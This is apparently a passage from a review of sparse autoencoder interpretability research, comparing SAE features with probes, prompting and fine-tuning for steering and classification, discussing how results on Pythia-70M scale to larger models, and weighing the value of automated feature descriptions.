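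Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that AxBench underestimated SAEs. They labelled features in Gemma 2 9B using the tags that people had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. For each feature and tag, they measured how well the feature's activity predicted the tag, then kept the 50 best pairs that also passed a simple test of the feature's effect on output. In AxBench, LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, had scored more than three times as high as SAEs on this model. On several of the sites, the selected features steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but prompting still did better.

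The selected features also steered better than random ones when both kept their original automatic labels, even without the test of effect on output, so the improvement doesn't come only from clearer labels. Choosing features that closely match a human category therefore seems to find some with causal effects. AxBench required each method to handle every concept on a fixed list, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen could drop any tag that no feature matched well. Their result shows that an SAE contains some good features for steering, but not that it has one for every concept a user might need.

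#### Classification with SAE features

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested SAE features on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, mainly with Gemma 2 9B. They trained classifiers on the 16 or 128 features that differed most between the two classes. For comparison, they trained five kinds of classifier directly on the model's activations.

The researchers asked whether SAEs would help someone who already had the other methods. For each task, they chose the classifier that did best on validation data and tested it on separate data, first without SAE classifiers among the options and then with them. With plenty of balanced data, they ended up choosing an SAE classifier for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. SAEs also gave no consistent benefit with little data, unbalanced classes or wrong labels, and they often did worse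 when the test data differed in kind from the training data.

Classifiers worked better with SAEs that had more features active at once, as Gao and colleagues had also found, although such SAEs tend to have lower interpretation scores.

*SynthSAEBench* (2026) reproduces the gap between linear probes and SAEs on artificial data, with an average F1 score of 0.974 for the probes and about 0.88 for the best SAE design. The features in this data are known, so errors in the labels can't be the whole explanation, though the probes have the advantage of training on the right answers. Some other studies report good results from SAE features. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) argues that these needn't contradict the negative results, because the studies differ in their features, classifiers and baselines, and in how they combine activations across tokens.

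### From Pythia-70M to larger models

A ranking of methods on Pythia-70M could change on a larger model. Pythia-70M has only six layers, and the SAE's lead over other methods had almost disappeared by the last one. If the lead shrinks because features near the output are best described by their effects, it should last through most of a 24-layer model and fade near the end. If it shrinks because each layer makes features more complex, it could disappear after five or six layers. Running the same comparison on all 24 layers of Pythia-410M would help distinguish these explanations.

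Larger models may also represent more abstract concepts, which are harder to explain from short passages. A method that does well on Pythia-70M by finding features for single words could lose its advantage on larger models. Another possible problem is that the trained Pythia's scores differed less from those of its random versions at 6.9B than at 70M.

The dictionaries usually differ too. The main Pythia-70M dictionaries had 1,024 features, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen used SAEs with about 131,000 features, each active on average on one token in 12,000. The two studies therefore differ in much more than the size of the language model.

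No study appears to have repeated the full comparison of SAEs, neurons, PCA and ICA across the Pythia sizes. Narrower comparisons suggest that large differences carry over better than small ones. SAEs kept their lead over neurons on larger models, and skip transcoders kept theirs over SAEs, though by a margin that varied. The small differences between C²R and other SAE designs changed direction from one setting to another.

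AxBench doesn't compare interpretation scores, but it tests the same methods on two model sizes. On steering, the 11 methods tested on both models rank in the same order when their scores are averaged over layers, though the gaps between them change. Prompting leads LoReFT, a fine-tuning method, by 0.003 on the 2B model and by 0.303 on the 9B model. On detection, the five best methods in its table score well above ordinary SAE features and PCA on both models, but their order changes. Prompting moves from fifth on the 2B model to first on the 9B model, and ReFT-r1 moves from first to fourth.

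The change in prompting's detection score can't be an effect of Gemma's size, because a separate language model does the detection by reading the passages, without using Gemma's activations. The concepts and passages differed between the two models, and this was enough to move prompting's average by 0.026. A comparison across model sizes should use the same test material where possible, or it may attribute the effect of different text to the model.

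Even results from two sizes of Gemma are a limited guide to Pythia-70M, which is more than 100 times smaller than the 9B model. A researcher who wants to apply a Pythia-70M result to a larger model could first repeat it on Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. If a slight lead in scores is unstable on those models, testing it on a much larger one is unlikely to be worthwhile.

### Whether descriptions are valuable in themselves

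Supporters of automated interpretation can reply that steering and classification are the wrong tests because someone has to choose the concepts, so the tests cover only hundreds of them. An automated pipeline needs no list of concepts and can describe and score millions of features at less than a cent each. Cunningham and colleagues mention the ambition of listing all of a model's features, which people couldn't do by hand, and using the list to guarantee that the model won't behave dangerously.

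A description can also be useful when a feature is a poor tool for steering. Prompting steers well because developers train models to follow instructions, but a successful prompt doesn't reveal what the model represents. In one of Kantamneni and colleagues' experiments, a language model read the descriptions of eight features in a classifier and ranked them by relevance to the task. On two of three tasks, keeping only the most relevant feature raised AUC on unfamiliar data by 0.024 and 0.052. The third task seemed to need all eight. The experiment was small, but its ranking relied on the descriptions and couldn't have been made from unlabelled activations.

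Critics want evidence that the scores predict causal role, usefulness or results on larger models before they accept that a higher score means better understanding. Kantamneni and colleagues argue that if sparse autoencoders help researchers understand models, they should improve performance on a practical task that is hard to fake. Researchers have no list of a model's true features, so they can raise a score without knowing whether they are getting closer to those features.

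Huang and colleagues question whether ordinary language is precise enough to explain neurons. More than 30% of the GPT-2 XL explanations contain the phrase "related to". An explanation about pizza and related food could cover pizza toppings, all Italian food, or both, and a scorer has to guess. They suggest using a more formal medium, such as a programming language, and studying groups of neurons instead of single ones. A program would be easier to test but might be much harder to write for a feature that responds to tone or topic.

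These criticisms are not all independent, because Christopher Potts of Stanford and three other researchers worked on both AxBench and the study of GPT-2 XL explanations. But Kantamneni's team, which has no authors in common with either, also found that simple baselines did as well as SAEs or better.

The strength of the critics' case depends on how someone uses the descriptions. A guarantee based on a list of features would need almost every description to be accurate, and the best-scoring explanations for GPT-2 XL neurons fell far short of that. Someone searching a large dictionary for features to examine by hand can tolerate many more errors, because they can check each candidate before relying on it.
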